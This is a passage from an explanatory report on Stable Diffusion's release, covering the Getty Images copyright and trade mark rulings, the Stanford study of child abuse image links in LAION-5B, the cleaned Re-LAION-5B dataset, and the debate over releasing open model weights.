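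The main question is how to read the phrase "its making". Getty argues that it is enough for the making of the weights to have involved unlawful copying, even if the weights never held a copy. The wording gives this reading some support, because the definition refers to how the article was made and does not mention what it contains. Getty also argues that if this reading is wrong, a company can copy British photographs in a country with weaker laws and then distribute the resulting model in Britain.

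Stability AI argues that an "infringing copy" must reproduce the work. On Getty's reading, a history book might be an infringing copy if its author had photocopied his sources without permission, even if he quoted none of them. Getty could answer that training shapes the weights far more directly than photocopies shape a book. That difference is real, but it concerns how strongly the pictures influenced the product, and the traditional test in copyright is whether the product reproduces them. The trial judge's reading seems more natural, though it leaves the gap that Getty complains of, which Parliament could close.

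### Downloads, hosted services and the August 2022 release

The judge also decided what would follow if a higher court disagreed with her and held that the weights were an infringing copy. Downloading the model in the United Kingdom would count as importing it. British users had downloaded v2 and its successor, Stable Diffusion XL, many times, perhaps millions. Stability AI would be liable for distributing both through Hugging Face.

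Getty accepted that its importation claim would not cover DreamStudio, which ran on computers outside the UK and sent British customers pictures but never the weights. A company that keeps its model on foreign servers could therefore sell the same images to British customers without importing anything. If Getty wins, the law will be stricter on companies that publish their weights than on those that keep them private, even if both trained on the same photographs.

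Stability AI knew of the risk before the release. Mostaque and others discussed it in an internal chat on 7 June 2022, eleven weeks earlier. They expected people to object that the model had been trained on their work without payment, and one participant predicted "a ton of noise over it" even if the company turned out to be legally in the clear.

For the August 2022 release, however, the judge found that Stability AI was not directly liable for downloads of versions 1.1 to 1.4, because CompVis had published them on its own pages. Getty pointed to emails in which Mostaque called Stable Diffusion "our" model while trying to raise money, and to a July chat in which he wrote "we will be releasing" it. She read these as the language of collaborators. Stability AI had helped with development, publicised the launch and linked to CompVis' pages from its website, but she found that a link only told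 people where to find the files.

The judge was deciding who had committed a particular legal wrong, so her finding does not mean that Stability AI had no responsibility for the release in the ordinary sense. Getty had expressly said it was not arguing that Stability AI was jointly liable with CompVis, and it had removed v1.5 from its case. As the findings stand, a victory for Getty on appeal would make Stability AI liable for downloads of v2 and later versions, but not for downloads of the model that started the dispute.

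### The watermarks

Getty had some success in London with its trade mark claims. Preview pictures on its websites carry a grey band with the name Getty Images or iStock, and customers who buy a licence get the picture without it. The band appeared so often in the training pictures that the model sometimes drew a distorted version of it on new ones. One user who asked v2.1 for a Japanese temple garden complained that half the results had something like Getty's watermark.

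The experts thought this was also memorisation, but only of the watermark. If a single watermarked photograph had been repeated many times, the model would have learned the whole photograph. To learn only the watermark, it probably had to be trained on many different pictures that carried it. A ghostly watermark in an output is therefore good evidence that Getty's pictures were in the training data, but it is no evidence that the weights retain any particular one.

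Stability AI argued that users had to contrive watermarked images and that they, not the company, were responsible for them. The judge rejected this for the older models. She found that Stability AI had infringed the iStock marks through v1, where people used it on the company's own services, and the Getty Images marks through v2. She relied on a handful of example images and could not say how often real users had got watermarks. For Stable Diffusion XL and the later v1.6, she had no evidence that any British user had seen one.

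Getty also argued that fake photographs under its name would damage its reputation for authentic news pictures. That claim failed because Getty produced no evidence at trial that anyone had used the models' fakes to spread misinformation. The judge called her trade mark findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" and awarded no additional damages. In December 2025 she refused Stability AI permission to appeal against the findings. By then the company had retired all the model versions concerned.

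## Child abuse images in the training data, and how the release was judged afterwards

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the index of web links from which Stable Diffusion's developers had taken their training images, included links to photographic child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) aimed to measure how much this material had contributed to training the models.

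### Warnings before the study

LAION had known of the risk since 2021, when its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, told a researcher on Discord that the group had tried to remove such links but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022, the month of the Stable Diffusion release, someone reported to Hugging Face an entry whose description suggested child abuse. Seven months later, one of the engineers behind the index replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Developers had been flagging at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

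Google trained the first version of its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller index. An audit of that index found pornography and racist slurs, and Google decided in 2022 not to make the model public, according to *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023).

But nobody had counted the abuse images. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, wrote before the study came out that people had searched hard for them and found none. American law makes such a search difficult because it forbids most people to view the material, even to check a dataset.

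### How Thiel searched without looking

David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, began investigating in September 2023 after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had found a disturbing caption in the index. Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the sample that prompted the tip produced no matches with known abuse images. He then chose entries more systematically, starting with those that LAION's own detector had scored as most likely to be pornographic.

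Thiel checked them with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. He sent only the web addresses, and the service fetched the pictures itself, so nobody at Stanford saw or stored them. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material, and they removed the false matches.

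He used the confirmed matches to select further entries to check. He also used a program from Thorn, a child protection charity, to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and compared the index with a list of exact fingerprints from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. An exact fingerprint matches only unaltered copies of a file, whereas PhotoDNA can also recognise similar pictures.

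Thiel checked more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about half of one percent of the index, though he had picked the entries most likely to contain abuse. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

### Why the published counts differ

Some news reports gave the larger number and others the smaller. The 1,008 confirmed instances include duplicates, so there are fewer distinct pictures. Reports of "hundreds" probably come from the study's abstract, which counts images already in the databases separately from newly discovered ones. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* attributed 1,673 references to the study, a figure that matches neither of the main totals.

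In its own later count, LAION (2024) compared the index with more than 16 million fingerprints of known or suspected abuse images and their web addresses, and removed 2,236 links. It called this number a strict upper bound on the links leading to material known to its partner organisations, because many of the links were probably dead. It said the result refuted claims that the index held "many thousands" of such links.

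The refutation goes too far, because LAION's method relied on exact fingerprints. It would have missed a resized copy of a known picture and could not detect pictures that nobody had reported. Thiel gave a higher estimate, a "gut feeling" that the true number was two to five times what he had found. About 30 percent of the links he tried no longer worked, and he expected abuse images to disappear faster than ordinary ones. His figure is a guess, but he was right that dead links matter, because the developers downloaded their pictures in 2022, when more of the links still worked.

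### Was the model trained on the images, and did they change it?

The index clearly held links to abuse images. Specialists who could lawfully view the images confirmed them, and LAION accepted the finding despite having a strong interest in contesting it.

The evidence that developers trained Stable Diffusion on some of these images is indirect but strong. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* stated it as fact, but Thiel had examined the public index, not the developers' copies of the images. According to the model card on Runway's v1.5 page, developers trained version 1 on subsets of the English-language part of LAION-5B, where LAION found 788 of Stanford's matches. They trained the early versions without a pornography filter, which might have removed these images.

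The developers did not use every English pair, but even a random tenth of the pairs would have included about 79 of the 788, so it is very unlikely that they missed them all. The same reasoning applies to v1.4 and v1.5, although most of the later argument was about v1.5.

It is much less certain how much the images changed what the model can produce. O'Brien and Hadero wrote that they had made it easier for AI systems to generate abuse imagery. But according to the passage of the study that 404 Media quoted, the amount of material did not necessarily have a drastic influence beyond the model's ability to combine sexual content with children, though "it likely does still exert influence". Thiel told Hendrix that somebody still needed to study how the material had affected v1.5.

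He was also worried that repeated pictures might lead the model to reproduce a particular victim's likeness. In the copyright research, the photographs that Stable Diffusion reproduced almost exactly had at least 200 duplicates each in the training data. If there were 3,226 abuse images in all, no more than 16 could have been repeated that often, so near-exact copies are unlikely to be common unless the true number was far higher. Repeated pictures could still have a weaker influence on the images the model generates.

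The wider mixture of training data probably mattered more than the abuse images alone. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn called v1.5 "a uniquely high risk" because its training data contained abuse images and also combined adult pornography with innocent pictures of children. Thorn did not try to measure the two effects separately. If the combination was enough by itself, deleting every illegal picture would not have made the early versions safe. Mostaque had made much the same argument when he defended the filtering of v2.0.

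Thorn also reported that models derived from v1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse imagery in the dark web communities devoted to it. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted to one such forum in a month and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). That count does not show which models people had used. In late 2023 Thiel also knew of at least five recent cases outside these communities in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

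### The replies from LAION and Stability AI

LAION (2023) took its datasets down on 19 December, the day before Stanford published. LAION said it had "zero tolerance" for illegal content, had applied its own "rigorous filters", and had only ever distributed links. Thiel gave it some credit for trying, but thought that with help from a child protection organisation it could have removed every image already recorded in the databases while building the index.

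LAION complained that it had learned of the study from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication. It argued that researchers who find a security problem normally tell the organisation first so that it can act. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION, but said the study was not meant as a "gotcha". He had reported the addresses to the child protection organisations, which could get the pictures themselves removed. Still, people could download the index for weeks after Stanford knew what was in it, and earlier notice might have shortened that time.

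Stability AI replied that Runway had released v1.5. It told The Register that it had not agreed with the decision to release it and had trained its own models on "a filtered subset" of LAION-5B. A spokesperson declined to say whether the company had known about the abuse images. Its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, said the company knew of no confirmed cases of such material on its platform, according to Forbes' *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023).

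The answer about the platform does not cover what people made with downloaded copies. The answer about filtering is good for v2.0. LAION later found that the great majority of the matched entries had scored above 0.99 on its unsafe-image detector. Stability AI's filter for v2.0 would have removed nearly all of them, and even the looser cut-off of 0.98 for v2.1 would have removed most. The company had therefore dealt with most of the problem a year before anyone measured it, but v1.4, which it had also promoted, lacked that protection.

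### The cleaned dataset

Thiel had first hoped to have the links to abuse images deleted from LAION-5B. But many people had copies of the index, and he realized that anyone who compared an old copy with a corrected one could have found the abuse images' addresses. By the end of 2023 he thought public sites should stop hosting the dataset altogether.

LAION removed the 2,236 suspect links along with millions of harmless ones, so that comparing the old and new datasets would not expose them. On 30 August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries, in two versions. For the first it removed some 65 million entries that had both a very high detector score and suspicious words in their text. For the second it removed about 176 million, including most of the pornography. LAION's staff matched only fingerprints, so they never had to open a suspect link.

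LAION cleaned the new index using the lists available in July 2024, so images missing from those lists could remain. It acknowledged that automated filters alone cannot keep child abuse images out of a dataset of this size, and urged other developers to obtain fingerprint lists from child protection organisations. It again advised strongly against using the data in commercial products.

Other datasets had the same problem. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported abuse images in a collection that had been available for download since June 2019. Unlike LAION-5B, it had attracted little public attention.

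### What became of version 1.5

Stanford's report asked for a clean dataset and also recommended that sites stop distributing models based on v1.5 unless somebody had added safeguards to them. Thiel thought that "the majority of the harm" lay in the models, but at the end of December 2023 he knew of no site that had removed one.

Eight months later, v1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than six million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum. Runway took the model down on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION published its cleaned index. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had recently asked Runway why the model was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models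 that it no longer maintained. The timing suggests that Harris's questions at least hastened the removal, but Runway has not confirmed this.

The model remained easy to get after the removal. Another large model-sharing site kept its copy and told IEEE Spectrum that it would act only on evidence of misuse. Other users uploaded v1.5 to Hugging Face again within about a week, and an undated listing there shows 2.36 million downloads of their copy. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre had expected this. "We can't take that back," he told O'Brien and Hadero, because so many people had the model on their own machines.

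Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, suggested fingerprinting models that people misuse, as the industry already does with abuse images, so that hosting sites could recognise and refuse them. This might work for exact copies on cooperative sites, but further training changes a model's weights, so an exact fingerprint would no longer match.

Richardson also asked Forbes whether a model trained on illegal material is itself illegal. American law prohibits possessing stored data that can be converted into an abuse image, so the answer might depend on whether the model has memorised its training images, much as it does in the copyright cases. The US Federal Trade Commission can also make companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, and had done so in five cases by the end of 2023. Such an order could bind Runway or Stability AI, but not the people who had already downloaded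 the weights.

### Who released Stable Diffusion?

Stability AI's description of its own part changed as the criticism grew. Its public announcement in August 2022 did not mention CompVis or Runway. In May 2023 the company told a Senate subcommittee that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release the model. In March 2024 it stated in a footnote to *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to a US agency considering rules for open models, that CompVis had released version 1.0 and Runway version 1.5. It dated its own "exclusive development" from late 2022.

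The footnote correctly identifies whose pages hosted the files, as the High Court later found for v1.1 to v1.4, but it omits the computing, funding and publicity that Stability AI provided. The company applied the distinction less strictly when describing its success. In the same submission, it said that its Stable Diffusion models underpin up to 80 percent of all AI-generated imagery, citing an estimate from August 2023, when v1.5 was still in wide use. *Stable Safety*, Stability AI's page of child protection commitments, again singles out the versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI".

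In his 2023 statement to the Senate, Mostaque had argued that open models and open datasets let outsiders find and correct risks. He had also signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for more caution with the most powerful AI models. He resigned as chief executive in March 2024 to work on decentralised AI.

Stability AI, Runway and CompVis do not appear to have published a formal review of the 2022 release. The nearest thing to one is LAION's account of its cleaned dataset, which describes what its filters missed and how it changed them, but covers only the data. In April 2024 Stability AI joined nine other companies in promising to follow Thorn's principles for preventing child abuse, under which developers should check training data and limit the distribution of models that can produce child abuse material.

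### What the case did to the argument over open release

Defenders of openness could point out that the Stanford study was possible only because LAION's data was public. OpenAI said it did not train on LAION's datasets, but outsiders could not examine what it used instead. Thiel suspected that closed models had similar problems to varying degrees. He told Hendrix that he did not oppose open-source principles and that companies with closed models should also let outsiders audit their data.

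The Stanford study is good evidence for open data but much weaker evidence for open weights, because it relied on the open dataset and could have been done without the weights. A company can publish either one without the other. Thiel noted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer but came with less information about their training. In its 2024 submission, Stability AI presented transparency as a benefit of open models but conceded that finding errors in training data also required access to the datasets.

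On misuse, the submission admitted that open models "pose unique challenges". It described four lines of defence: safer training, filters on hosted services, laws that bind users, and checks by the sites where people share pictures. v1.5 lacked the safer training, and the filters on hosted services did not apply to someone running it at home. That left the law and the sharing sites, which usually become involved only after someone has made a picture.

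Thiel judged v1.5 more harshly, calling the models based on it "a pretty clear net negative" and citing their tendency to sexualise women as well as the abuse imagery. He did not weigh this in any detail against the benefits to artists and developers. Stability AI described those benefits at length but did not try to weigh them against the harm to children.

Thiel and Stability AI agreed on one point of regulation, that the amount of computation used to train an AI model is a poor guide to harm. Several governments had begun to single out models on that basis. Training Stable Diffusion v1.4, for example, took 150,000 processor-hours. Even if every processor had run at its rated peak of 312 trillion operations a second, the total would have been about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a sixtieth of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk".

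*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested whether removing pictures of children from training data would prevent misuse, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to generate, requiring up to ten extra attempts, according to an account from CISPA, a German research centre. The study concluded that current filtering methods give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones, whose users can alter the weights. These methods also make a model worse at depicting children for legitimate purposes.

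The result does not apply directly to v2.0, because Stability AI had removed pornography from the training data and kept images of children. That filter may have missed less, since pornography may be easier for a detector to recognise than a child somewhere in a picture. But users can also alter the weights of v2.0.
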